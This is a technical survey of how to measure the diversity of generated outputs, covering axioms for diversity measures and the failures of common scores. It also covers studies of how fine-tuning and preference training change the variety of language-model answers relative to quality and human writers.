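Without the continuity rule, a poor measure can satisfy the other two rules. One such measure counts the distinct items and uses average distance only to break ties. Someone could get a nearly perfect score by placing all the items at a few far-apart points and then moving each one slightly, so that every item counts as distinct.

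### Where common measures go wrong

Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that average distance can rate duplicates as more diverse than an even spread, using 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Four piles of four points, one at each corner, have an average distance of 0.91, while an even spread over the square has only 0.71. No arrangement scores higher than the four piles. Of the 120 pairs of points, only 24 share a corner and have a distance of 0, and the other 96 are at least 1 apart, so the copies lower the average only a little. A program that picked pictures to maximize average distance could therefore choose many copies of a few extreme pictures.

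The largest distance in the set is a worse measure, since two piles of eight at opposite corners reach the maximum of 1.41. The smallest distance falls to 0 if the set contains a single pair of duplicates, however well spread the other points are, while a set with less variety but no duplicates scores 0.11. A measure called energy, based on the average of 1 divided by each distance, has the same weakness. Mironov and Prokhorenkova still consider the smallest distance and energy good targets for a program that is building a varied set, because optimizing them pushes the closest items apart. However, both are unreliable for comparing existing sets.

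The Vendi Score, the effective number based on eigenvalues, violates monotonicity. Mironov and Prokhorenkova put three points on a circle, with gaps of 0.6 and 1.4 radians between neighbors, and used the cosine of the angle as the similarity. They then moved the third point 0.1 radians further from both of the others. Monotonicity requires the score to rise, but it fell from 1.941 to 1.916.

Negative similarities cause part of the problem. Points more than a quarter of a circle apart have a negative cosine, and the Vendi Score treats a similarity of −1 much like a similarity of 1. Two points on opposite sides of a circle score 1, the same as two identical points. But the fault can occur even when similarities are never negative. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, applied the Gaussian similarity, which is always positive, to three points. When the distance between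 two of the points grew from 1.76 to 1.99, while the third stayed at distance 1 from both, the Vendi Score fell from 2.294 to 2.288.

RKE, the version of the Vendi Score based on squared similarities, violates the uniqueness rule. Suppose three points lie on a circle with gaps of 1.1 and 0.4 radians, and the middle point moves onto the third. The set now contains a duplicate, but RKE rises from 1.76 to 1.79 because the middle point has also moved away from the first.

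The table shows which axioms each measure satisfies, according to Mironov and Prokhorenkova, and how the computing time grows with the number of items n. It includes a family of measures from ecology that Leinster and Cobbold introduced in *Measuring diversity* (2012) to account for both how similar species are and how common they are.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
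| Average distance | yes | no | yes | n² |
| Largest distance | no | no | yes | n² |
| Smallest distance | no | no | yes | n² |
| Energy | no | no | yes | n² |
| Share of distinct items | no | yes | no | n |
| Length of the shortest round trip through all items | no | no | yes | NP-hard |
| Determinant of the similarity table | no | no | yes | n³ |
| Vendi Score | no | no | yes | n³ |
| RKE | yes | no | yes | n² |
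| Leinster and Cobbold's family | yes | no | yes | n² |
| MultiDimVolume | yes | yes | yes | NP-hard |
| IntegralMaxClique | yes | yes | yes | NP-hard |

Only the last two, which Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed themselves, satisfy all three axioms. The "yes" for RKE's monotonicity depends on no similarity being negative, because RKE squares similarities and would turn −0.5 into 0.25.

#### How often the failures happen

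A single counterexample shows that a measure breaks an axiom, but not that the fault matters in practice, so Ban and colleagues looked for the same faults in photographs. They divided the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs into 5,000 groups of ten, each from one class, and compared the photographs using DINOv2 embeddings. To test monotonicity, they increased the distance between two photographs in a group and kept the other 44 distances the same. To test uniqueness, they replaced one photograph with a copy of another. They did this for every possible pair and counted how often the score moved the wrong way.

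| Measure | One distance grows a little (typically 5%) | One distance grows as far as possible (typically 39%) | A copy replaces a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0% | 0% | 18.9% |
| Vendi Score | 0.1% | 33.6% | 1.8% |
| Determinant | 20.5% | 88.2% | 0% |
| RKE | 0% | 0% | 12.7% |

The Vendi Score often violated monotonicity when the change was large, but only slightly. When the score fell, the typical drop was 0.045%, and no drop reached 1%, so these failures are unlikely to reverse the order of two image generators whose Vendi Scores differ by 10%. The uniqueness failures of average distance are more worrying. Replacing a photograph with a copy raised the average distance nearly one time in five, typically by 1.5%. These rates come from groups of only ten pictures, and for the three measures other than average distance they also depend on the width of the Gaussian. At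 twice the width, the Vendi Score fell after 62% of the largest increases.

### Two measures that satisfy the axioms but take too long

Mironov and Prokhorenkova built MultiDimVolume and IntegralMaxClique to prove that the three axioms do not contradict each other. Four points on a line are enough for a useful test of a diversity measure. Average pairwise distance is 0.67 for points at 0, 0, 1 and 1, but only 0.56 for evenly spaced points at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it ranks the set with duplicates as more diverse.

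For each group size from two items up to the whole set, MultiDimVolume finds the group whose pairwise distances have the largest product, then adds up these products. Any group with a duplicate has a product of 0, so for the two piles only the groups of two contribute, and the score is 1. For the even spread, the largest products are 1 for two points, 0.222 for three and 0.016 for four, so the score is about 1.24.

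For each threshold t, IntegralMaxClique finds the largest group in which every two items are at least t apart and adds up the distances within that group. The score is the integral of this total over all values of t. It is 1 for the two piles and about 1.78 for the even spread.

Both measures require a search for the best group of items, and the number of possible groups doubles with each new item, reaching about 10³⁰ for a set of 100. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that computing either score is NP-hard by showing that a fast method would also solve the maximum clique problem. That problem is to find the largest group of party guests who all know one another, given a list of which pairs are acquainted. If the guests are treated as items, with acquainted pairs slightly further apart than strangers, the size of that group can be worked out from either score. No one has found a method for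 the clique problem that stays fast as the number of guests grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova suggest that an NP-hard measure could still work for small sets, such as 100 recommendations. But besides being slow to compute, MultiDimVolume can produce extremely large values. If 100 items are all at distance 2 from each other, the product for the full set is 2⁴⁹⁵⁰, which has about 1,500 digits. Taking a suitable root of each product fixes this, and the measure still satisfies the axioms.

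They also prove that no measure with all three properties can be the sum of a part that depends on one item's distances and a part that depends on the rest of the set. Total distance has this form, so a program that swaps one item for another only has to recalculate that item's distances. This shortcut doesn't work for a measure with all three properties.

### Geometric Kernel Diversity

Ban and colleagues found a measure that satisfies the axioms and is practical to compute, for a restricted class of distances. The measure, Geometric Kernel Diversity, treats each item as a point in space and places a smooth hill over it. Every hill has the same shape and a volume of 1. The score is the combined volume of the hills, counting any overlap once.

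A single item scores 1. A duplicate adds nothing, because its hill coincides with the original's. A new item far from all the others adds nearly 1. The score is therefore an effective number between 1 and the number of distinct items. For two items at distance r, it is

score = 1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²)

where σ sets the scale, or roughly how far apart two items must be to count as different. Two items 2σ apart score about 1.71. For n points in order along a line, the same fraction is added for each gap Δ between neighbors:

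score = 1 + Σ Δᵢ / √(Δᵢ² + 4σ²)

With σ = 0.1, the two piles at 0, 0, 1 and 1 have gaps of 0, 1 and 0, so their score is 1 + 1/√1.04, or about 1.98. The even spread has three gaps of 1/3, each adding about 0.857 to the initial 1, for a score of about 3.57. Geometric Kernel Diversity therefore ranks the even spread above the two piles, the reverse of the ranking by average distance.

| Scale σ | Two piles | Even spread |
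|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 3.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 3.57 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.49 |

The order is the same at each scale, but the gap almost disappears when σ is as large as the distance between the piles. The axioms hold for every σ, so they can't be used to choose it. The user has to decide how much difference is meaningful, as with a similarity function.

#### What the proof covers

Ban and colleagues prove that their measure satisfies all three axioms when the distances are Euclidean, that is, straight-line distances in a space with any number of dimensions. Uniqueness is the easiest to prove, because a new point's hill always covers some space that no other hill does.

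Monotonicity is hard to prove. Moving hills apart ought to reduce their overlap, but there may be no way to slide the points from their old positions to their new ones without bringing some pair closer on the way. For solid balls of equal size in three or more dimensions, it is still an open question whether the combined volume can shrink when every distance grows or stays the same. Ban and colleagues avoid this difficulty by choosing a hill shape that is a mixture of bell curves, for which a 2025 theorem by Mourtada gives the comparison they need.

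The restriction to Euclidean distances is fairly mild. Straight-line distances between embeddings always qualify. So does √(2 − 2s), where s is any similarity function that the Vendi Score accepts, although a table of similarities must first be converted into coordinates. The restriction excludes distances that no arrangement of points in Euclidean space could produce, such as when A is 1 away from B and B is 1 away from C, but A is 3 away from C. A language model that judges pairs of answers separately can easily produce such distances. Mironov and Prokhorenkova's axioms cover these cases too, and no one yet knows whether a measure that satisfies the axioms for all distances can be fast to compute.

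Ban and colleagues prove that two older measures, MultiDimVolume and IntegralMaxClique, remain NP-hard to compute even when the distances are Euclidean. They also prove that no efficient randomized algorithm can approximate these measures unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

#### What it costs to compute

For points in one or two dimensions, Ban and colleagues give an exact method that takes time proportional to n log n. In three dimensions, the time is proportional to n². They have no efficient exact method for four or more dimensions, and the DINOv2 embeddings in their own photograph test have 1,024. For these cases they estimate the score by random sampling:

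1. Pick one of the n items at random, and then a random spot inside its hill.
2. Pick items at random, one after another, until the spot lies inside the hill of one of them.
3. Count the picks in step 2, and repeat the process many times.

The average number of picks equals the score. If all n items are identical, the first pick always succeeds and the average is 1. If they are all far apart, each spot lies in only one hill, and finding that hill takes n picks on average.

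By Ban and colleagues' formula, it takes about three billion picks to estimate the score of 10,000 pictures to within 1% with 95% probability. Each pick compares two full embeddings, and modern hardware can manage that many comparisons. But a 1% error may be too large. In the example where the Vendi Score fell as two of three points moved apart, Geometric Kernel Diversity rose by only 0.3%, so a 1% error could easily make the rise look like a fall. Halving the error takes about four times as many picks.

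Ban and colleagues show that their measure obeys the axioms. They do not argue that it is better for any particular application, and they did not compare it with human judgments, so their results do not show how well it ranks real generators.

Choosing the most varied set can also be hard, even when any one set can be scored quickly. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten pictures out of 100. Emmerich, Pereverdieva and Deutz (2026), in *Selecting a Maximum Solow-Polasky Diversity Subset in General Metric Spaces Is NP-hard*, prove that this selection problem is NP-hard for Solow–Polasky diversity, or magnitude, which is the sum of the entries in the inverse of the similarity table. They note that it is also NP-hard for total distance and for the smallest distance, which are both easy to compute for a given set. With Geometric Kernel Diversity, each new item adds less to the score as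 the set grows. By a classical result, repeatedly adding the item that raises the score most reaches at least 63% of the best possible score for measures of this type.

### The axioms rule out any penalty for repetition

Uniqueness and continuity together imply that a set with one terrier and two identical poodles must have the same score as a set with two identical terriers and one poodle. By uniqueness, the set with two poodles must score lower than a set in which a slightly altered copy of the terrier replaces the second poodle. As the alteration shrinks to nothing, the score of the altered set approaches that of the set with two identical terriers, by continuity. The set with two terriers therefore can't score lower than the set with two poodles. The same argument with the breeds swapped shows the reverse, so the two scores must be equal.

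Moving copies one at a time extends the result to sets of any size. If a model gives 100 answers, 97 copies of one answer plus three others must score the same as 25 copies of each. The random-sampling method shows how this works in Geometric Kernel Diversity when the four answers are far apart. In the first set, 97% of the spots fall on the repeated answer, where a match takes 100/97 picks on average, and 3% fall on the other three, where a match takes 100. The overall average is 0.97 × 100/97 + 0.03 × 100 = 1 + 3 = 4. With 25 copies of each answer, a match always takes four picks on average, so the overall average is again 4.

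Mironov and Prokhorenkova consider this result sensible, because copies add nothing new to a set. Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues make it an explicit requirement in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*. Under their "twin property", adding an exact copy should not change the score. They also require that adding a new item never lower it. The Vendi Score meets neither requirement. A terrier and a boat with nothing in common score 2, and adding an exact copy of the terrier lowers the score to 1.89.

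Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, also prove the twin property for their measure, along with a weaker form of monotonicity that covers only the case where every distance grows by the same factor. The version they use most is a quarter of the sum of the squared lengths of the links in the shortest network that connects all the items. This version gives the two piles on the line a score of 0.25 and the even spread 0.083, so PLDiv, like average distance, wrongly rates the piles as more diverse.

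### Measures that count imbalance

Leinster and Cobbold start from the share pᵢ of each species and the similarity Zᵢⱼ of every two species, from 0 to 1. They first calculate how ordinary each species is, meaning the expected similarity between a member of that species and a randomly chosen individual:

ordinarinessᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

A rare species can be very ordinary if it resembles a common one. The diversity of order q is then

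diversity = ( Σ pᵢ × ordinarinessᵢ^(q−1) )^(1/(1−q))

with limits for q = 1 and infinite q. As with the Vendi Score's orders, a low q gives more weight to rare kinds. The table shows the scores for the two sets of 100 answers when the four answers have nothing in common.

| Order q | 97 copies of one answer and three others | 25 copies of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 4 |
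| 2 | 1.06 | 4 |
| Infinity | 1.03 | 4 |

Only order 0 gives the two sets the same score, and only when the answers have nothing in common. If two answers have similarity 0.5, their order 0 score is 1.33 with equal shares and 1.13 with shares of 90% and 10%. The family therefore fails the uniqueness axiom.

The similarity-sensitive measure also satisfies rules that matter when outputs need sorting into kinds. In *Entropy and diversity*, Leinster (2020) proves that merging two identical species leaves the score unchanged and that, for any order, a small change in the similarities changes the score only slightly. Suppose three unrelated species have shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, and biologists split the largest into two equal species. At infinite order, the score doubles from 1.67 to 3.33 if they treat the new species as unrelated, but rises only to 1.75 if they give the pair a similarity of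 0.9. A measure of generated text needs the same stability, because two people who group answers by meaning will rarely group them in exactly the same way.

*Decomposing diversity into measures of evenness, similarity, and richness* points out that equal shares do not generally maximize diversity when the measure accounts for similarity. If a set contains two nearly identical terriers and a boat, giving each a third of the outputs makes two thirds of them terriers. Diversity at order 1 is then about 1.89, and it rises to about 2 if the boat gets half and each terrier a quarter. Leinster proves that for any table of similarities, some set of shares maximizes diversity at every order at once.

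### When range matters and when balance does

The disagreement over copies is about purpose. Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018) distinguish three concepts of diversity in discussions of science, each of which tends to come with its own reasons for wanting diversity. Leinster makes a similar point about the choice of order, writing that "No single viewpoint is right or wrong". His example is the great apes. There are eight species, but 99.99% of the individuals are human. A conservationist has good reason to count eight species, while someone describing the typical great ape might as well count one.

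Range matters most when someone will look through all the outputs and keep the best, as in drug search. The three axioms suit this case, and they also suit a fixed collection, such as a list of recommendations, where a copy takes the place of something new.

Balance matters for training data and when people see only a few outputs each. Suppose the shares in the two sets of answers are two models' true probabilities, and a user asks for five answers. The 97% model gives the same answer all five times in about 86% of cases, compared with about 0.4% for the balanced model. A score of 4 for both models would not reflect this difference, which almost every user would notice.

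Balance is also easier than range to estimate from a sample. In samples of 100 answers from the 97% model, the number of distinct answers can vary from 1 to 4, while the score at order 2 will nearly always be close to 1.06. Anyone using a range measure to compare models, rather than finished sets, therefore needs samples large enough to include the rare answers.

The axioms also take the distances as given, so the user still has to choose distances that reflect meaning. With raw pixel distances and a small σ, Geometric Kernel Diversity counts every frame of static as a separate item.

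## What do separate measurements show about language models?

A base language model has only learned to continue text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on people's preferences between answers. A common claim is that preference training makes answers better but more alike. Kirk and colleagues found less variety after RLHF, a form of preference training. In an experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, a judge preferred the post-trained Olmo 3 model's stories, although they varied less in meaning. Testing the claim requires measuring quality and variety separately.

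### Diversity at each stage of training

Khoriaty and colleagues compared four versions of OLMo-2-7B that its developers released at successive stages of training: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after direct preference optimization (DPO), and the final model after reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Their measure, mentioned earlier, uses a second language model as a predictor. The predictor's surprise at an answer is −log₂ of the probability it gives to that answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes (roughly, letters). For n answers to one prompt,

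score = 2^(−s) × aₙ

where s is the average surprise when the predictor reads each answer alone, and aₙ is its surprise at the last answer after reading all the others, averaged over many orderings. The factor 2^(−s) is the coherence term, which keeps random characters from scoring well. Suppose the average surprise is 1 bit per byte, so the coherence term is 0.5. If reading nine other answers lowers the surprise only to 0.9, the score is 0.45. If the answers are near-copies and the surprise falls to 0.1, the score is 0.05.

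The researchers drew ten answers per prompt from each version, using 200 general instructions and 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark of requests that have many good answers. Surprise per byte falls as a text goes on, so they cut all the answers to a prompt to the same length. They also dropped prompts with very short answers, which left 150 general instructions and 39 NoveltyBench prompts. The table shows the average scores.

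| Version of OLMo-2-7B | General instructions | NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After example answers | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Diversity fell at every stage on both sets of prompts, which supports the claim that training makes answers more alike. But training on example answers, rather than preference training, caused most of the drop, accounting for about three quarters of the total on general instructions and almost two thirds on NoveltyBench. The final stage had very little effect.

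Before the experiment, Khoriaty and colleagues registered three predictions: the base model would score higher than the fine-tuned one, the fine-tuned one higher than the DPO version, and the base model higher than the final one. They report that all three held on both sets of prompts. However, their table gives a p-value of 1.0 for the second prediction on general instructions, which would mean no support for it. This is probably a mistake in the table, since the average drop over those 150 prompts was 0.044, about two thirds of a standard deviation.

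Some of the drop may come from plainer wording. If ten answers have nothing in common, reading nine of them doesn't help to predict the tenth, and the score is s × 2^(−s), where s is the average surprise in bits per byte. This is at most about 0.53, so the base model was already close to the maximum, but it is only 0.40 when s is 0.6. Answers in very predictable prose would therefore score lower than the base model's even if they were all about different things. But the answers probably did become more alike in content. The later versions' answers were also easier to predict than the base model's from the second answer onwards, when the predictor had earlier answers to compare with, and a measure based on Sentence-BERT embeddings showed the same loss on the same prompts.

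The study controls for quality only through the coherence term, which measures how likely the text is, not whether it answers the prompt. The base model received the bare prompt, while the other versions received it in the chat format they were trained on. A base model may continue a bare instruction with more instructions, or as if it were part of a web page, and ten such continuations would look highly varied. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that a set of answers can be diverse by their measure even when all of them fail. The study also limited answers to 100 tokens, so it compares only the openings of longer ones, where assistants tend to use stock phrases.

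### Counting variety only among outputs that work

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety among useless outputs has little practical value. They propose effective semantic diversity, which counts variety only among outputs that meet a standard of quality. In its simplest form, for K outputs,

effective semantic diversity = (number of different meanings among the valid outputs) / K

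The researchers started with computer code because a program can check both its validity and its meaning. They adapted 108 programming contest problems by keeping only the description of the input. One prompt, for example, asks for a function that processes a list of items, each made of four real numbers, and lets the model decide what the function does. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns a result on every test input. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same results on every test input, even if their code looks different.

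The simple count depends on the number of samples. If a model can write only ten different programs, the score can't exceed 10/32 for 32 samples or 10/1,000 for 1,000. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore used the share of pairs of outputs that differ, which approaches a fixed value as the number of samples grows.

The pairwise formula for programs counts a working program and a broken one as different. Suppose a model writes the same program ten times, but it crashes five times. Then 25 of the 45 pairs count as different, and the score is 0.56. If the program always worked, the score would be 0. The formula can therefore score a model higher for being unreliable, which the simple count does not.

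#### Results for programs

The study compared 19 models based on four versions of Meta's Llama, using three styles of prompt. Preference training reduced variety on the ordinary measures. The table compares models trained on example answers with models that also went through reinforcement learning. Each figure is the change in standard deviations, so a negative number means the models with reinforcement learning scored lower.

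| Measure | All programs | Valid programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that are valid | +3.19 | |
| Semantic diversity | +2.49 | −3.12 |
| Variety of code structure | −2.43 | −0.28 |
| Variety of wording | −1.20 | +0.08 |
| Embedding distance | −2.29 | −2.25 |

Reinforcement learning raised effective semantic diversity, although every other measure of variety for the full set of programs fell. Among valid programs alone, the semantic result reversed, so the models were repeating themselves more when their programs worked. They came out ahead because many more of their programs worked. (The changes in structure and wording among valid programs are small enough to be chance.)

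Suppose a fine-tuned model writes 32 programs, of which 16 run, and 14 of those are distinct. After reinforcement learning, 30 run, and 20 of those are distinct. The share of working programs that are distinct falls from 88% to 67%, but effective diversity, the share of all 32 programs that both run and are distinct, rises from 44% to 63%. The second model is the better choice for someone who wants many different working programs, but it has also become more repetitive, which matters when studying how training changes a model's behavior.

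These findings rest on only some of the 19 models. The researchers compared models only within the same training project, so the comparison in the table seems to cover just three pairs, all from the Tulu 3 project, with three prompt styles each. For DPO, the gain in effective diversity over supervised fine-tuning was small (0.39) and could be due to chance.

Larger models had slightly higher effective diversity than smaller ones from the same family. But models with only about 500 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, often had the highest effective diversity per parameter. This could matter to someone generating synthetic training data on a limited budget.

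#### Results for stories

Stories have no test inputs, so Shypula and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to grade the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, both from 0 to 1. The models wrote stories for 100 prompts from an online collection. The score for a pair is

quality of story 1 × quality of story 2 × (1 − similarity)

There is no cut-off here, but a bad story adds little to the total, however unusual it is. The table gives the results for eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, averaged over the three prompt styles and multiplied by 100.

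| Version | Quality | Embedding distance | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
| Example answers (Tulu 3) | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| Preference training (Tulu 3, DPO) | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (Tulu 3) | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |

The base model has the highest diversity by embedding distance, and the model trained with reinforcement learning has the lowest. By effective diversity, the base model is lowest and the three tuned versions are about equal. Shypula and colleagues write that preference-tuned models have higher effective diversity than fine-tuned ones for stories as well as code, but the two are about equal in these figures.

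The two models tied on effective diversity because the stories became both much better and much more alike with reinforcement learning, and the two changes cancelled out. Dividing effective diversity by the square of the quality gives a rough idea of how different the stories were, apart from how good they were. The result is about 0.59 for the model trained on example answers and 0.24 for the one with reinforcement learning.

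The gain over the base model isn't universal either. The study also included four chat models that Meta had tuned itself, and on stories all four had lower effective diversity than their base models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 4.0, compared with 9.3 for its base model. Its average quality, 28.6, was also slightly lower than the base model's. This is surprising for a model trained to follow instructions, and may be due to how the experiment prompted it.

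Some measures of variety are also less reliable for base models because their outputs are often poor. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), a language model judged which of two sets of sentences was more varied, and it agreed with people on 80.6% of a sample. Measures based on wording matched the model's judgments well for good sentences but often failed for poor ones, while measures based on content were reliable for both. Embedding distance is based on content, so a base model's high score may correctly show that its stories vary, even though many of them are bad.

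### What the threshold hides

The standard for counting a program as valid is very low. A function that returns its input unchanged is valid, and so is one that returns the input plus 1. The two count as different meanings. A stricter standard, such as whether a programmer would find the function useful, could change the ranking. Both models in the earlier example would score lower if only five programs from each met that standard.

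Comparing models on a small, fixed number of samples also favors the more reliable one. Suppose a heavily tuned model can write 20 different working programs for a task and always succeeds, while a less tuned one can write 200 but fails on half its tries. Suppose also that each model is equally likely to produce any of its working programs. With 32 tries, the tuned model produces about 16 different working programs and the other about 15. With 320 tries, the tuned model produces 20 and the other about 110. When outputs are easy to check, as code is, a user can discard the failures and keep sampling, so the number of different working outputs a model can produce matters more than its success rate. The success rate matters more if a person has to read every output.

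Both sets of results can therefore be right. OLMo-2-7B's answers became more alike at each stage, while the Tulu 3 models with reinforcement learning still gave more distinct working programs per attempt. The disagreement about whether preference training harms diversity is partly about whether "diversity" should mean how much answers differ or how many distinct working answers a model gives per attempt. Jain and colleagues similarly argued that the supposed trade-off between quality and diversity may come largely from poor measures of both.

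### Weighing each answer by its quality

A threshold treats an output just above it the same as an excellent one. The alternative is to weight outputs by quality, and one way to do that is the quality-weighted Vendi Score:

quality-weighted Vendi Score = (average quality of the outputs) × (Vendi Score)

Ten unrelated stories of quality 1 score 10, and ten copies of one such story score 1. But the formula multiplies the average quality by the Vendi Score, both computed over the whole set, so the score can rise even when the varied outputs are bad. Suppose five outputs are copies of one story of quality 1 and the other five are unrelated strings of gibberish with quality 0. The Vendi Score is about 4.47 and the average quality is 0.5, for a score of 2.24. Replacing half the copies with gibberish more than doubles the score, although a reader still gets only one story.

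Diversity coverage avoids this by adding up quality only after removing duplicates. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, define it for a set of B answers as

diversity coverage = (total quality of the distinct answers) / (highest total that B answers could reach)

Suppose a model tells five jokes, and a judge scores them 8, 8, 6, 5 and 3 out of 10. If the first two are the same joke, the scores of the distinct jokes add up to 22. The best possible total is 50, so diversity coverage is 44%. In the example with copies and gibberish, diversity coverage is 10% both before and after the replacement.

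A reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, scores quality, and a classifier from NoveltyBench labels pairs of answers as equivalent or not. In its original test, the classifier matched human judgments on 79% of pairs. Counting the distinct answers among 50 can take more than 1,000 of these comparisons, so the count is only approximate.

Liu and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, asking each for as many valid answers as possible and using 50 answers per prompt. The prompts included 1,000 requests from real users that are part of NoveltyBench. On 30% of these prompts, no model beat all the others by at least 5%, and on the rest the winner varied. They therefore trained a router, a small program that predicts which model will do best on a given prompt. The table gives the results on the held-out prompts, a fifth of the total.

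| Choice of model | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality of distinct answers | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model for each prompt | 27.8 | 3.6 | 18.1% |
| Best single model | 42.6 | 2.9 | 23.8% |
| Router | 38.1 | 3.5 | 26.3% |
| Best model for each prompt, picked afterwards | 38.8 | 4.4 | 33.0% |

The single model with the highest diversity coverage was a version of OLMo-2 with only one billion parameters. It scored highest because it gave many distinct answers, although their quality was lower than a random model's. Under this formula, 42 different answers of quality 3 score slightly higher than 25 of quality 5, though many users would prefer the 25. The separate columns show the model's lower quality, while diversity coverage alone would make it look like the best choice.

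The router recovered only about a quarter of the gap between the best single model and the best model for each prompt. Part of that gap is probably luck, because the highest of 18 noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

Asking for all the answers in one list gave higher coverage than asking for one random answer at a time. The best single model's coverage was 23.8% with the list and 18.5% without it. But answer quality fell as the list went on, and answers requested one at a time were better on average. NoveltyBench's score gives less credit to later answers, on the grounds that users lose patience. Liu and colleagues drop this discount because they want to judge the set regardless of order.

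### Comparing models with human writers

The scores so far don't say how much variety to expect. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, use people as the standard. Their method resembles the coverage measures for images, which draw balls around real examples, but the real examples are human answers to an open-ended request. They turn every answer into an embedding and count two answers as close if the distance between them is at most ε. To set ε, they find the distance from each human answer to its fifteenth-nearest human neighbor and take the median. Then

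in-boundary rate = (model answers close to at least one human answer) / (all model answers)

coverage = (human answers close to at least one model answer) / (all human answers)

The in-boundary rate measures plausibility, and coverage measures breadth. In one illustration, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. Its first two ideas match human ones, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3. Those two ideas cover three of the four human ones, all but the belt, so coverage is 3/4.

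Yang and colleagues used three tasks: listing uses for a rope (4,000 human answers), naming ten words as different from each other as possible (1,000 lists), and writing Harry Potter fan fiction (4,435 excerpts of 200 to 250 words). They split the human answers at random into a reference sample and a second sample of equal size. The second sample shows how well other people's answers would cover the reference. They repeated the split 50 times and tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters at two temperatures, using as many model answers as human ones.

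| Source of answers | Rope uses: in-boundary | Rope uses: coverage | Word lists: in-boundary | Word lists: coverage | Fan fiction: in-boundary | Fan fiction: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature 0.3 | 0.971 | 0.208 | 0.985 | 0.220 | 0.973 | 0.399 |
| Models, temperature 1.0 | 0.917 | 0.495 | 0.969 | 0.552 | 0.959 | 0.534 |
| Other people | 0.900 | 0.889 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.885 |

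By this measure, the models' answers were at least as plausible as people's, but they covered much less of the human range. At the higher temperature, the models covered a little over half of the human answers, while a new group of people covered almost nine tenths. The models' high in-boundary rates partly result from the same lack of variety. About one human answer in ten was unlike anything in the reference sample, and a model that writes only typical answers will rarely write one that unusual.

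When Yang and colleagues ranked the human answers from typical to peripheral, people covered the peripheral ones less well, and the gap between people and models was widest there. In fan fiction, one model more often covered passages that named characters and places from the original books and had more dialogue. It more often missed passages with characters from outside the series and fragmentary sentences.

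The size of the gap depends on ε. For rope uses, the models' coverage was 40% of the human level with the usual ε, 21% with a smaller one and 60% with a larger one. Coverage was below the human level on average for all three tasks at every setting. To check whether closeness means similarity, two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of nearest neighbors. For rope uses, 77% of the covered pairs were clearly similar, compared with 23% of the uncovered ones. But only 32% of the covered fan fiction pairs clearly shared events, so in that task "covered" often means only that two stories share a setting or theme.

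The fan fiction result is also the hardest to interpret because the human and model texts were produced differently. Each model received the same short request at least 2,000 times and wrote complete stories, while the human texts are excerpts from stories that thousands of fans wrote for one another. Yang and colleagues say they can't separate the models' habits from these differences. The study doesn't grade quality, so it can't show whether the human answers that the models missed were good. Yang and colleagues also say that broader coverage isn't automatically desirable, and that researchers and the communities concerned should decide how much they want.

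### When models should agree

When a question has only one correct answer, the answer should not vary. A hundred people who ask for the safe dose of a medicine should all get the same figure, whichever model they use. A loss of variety during training may then be a sign of success, because a model that has learned the answer stops guessing. An average across many prompts, such as the one in the OLMo-2-7B study, combines this desirable loss with the undesirable kind.

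Even diversity coverage can mislead for questions with one correct answer. The best possible total is then the quality of that answer, so a model that gives 50 different answers, one of them right, scores 100%, even though a user who got one of those answers at random would have a 2% chance of getting the right one. Liu and colleagues removed prompts without several correct answers from one of their test sets, so this doesn't affect their results there, but anyone applying the formula to ordinary questions would have to do the same.

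One concern is that language models give similar answers to requests that allow many, and that different models' answers resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users in a dataset called Infinity-Chat. They call the sameness they found the "Artificial Hivemind" and worry that repeated exposure to similar outputs will make human thought more uniform. In one example, described by the technology news site The Decoder, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the 1,250 answers fell into only two main clusters.

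If models differ little, a user can't get more variety by switching to another company's model. Yang and colleagues similarly found that when they pooled the answers of several models, each additional model covered few new human answers. The whole pool contained more answers than a single human sample but still covered less.

The outputs of different models may be growing more similar. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) measured the average cosine distance between the outputs of models from different companies over three years of releases. When 68 models were asked for original uses of everyday objects, the distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest releases to less than 0.40 among the latest. For the broader range of requests in Infinity-Chat, the fitted decline across 67 models was only 0.0017 per release period, or about 0.013 over the nine periods, and most of it came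 from 2025 onwards. Cosine distance does not measure quality. Early models that misunderstood the task would be far from the others, so some of the decline could come from models getting better at following instructions.

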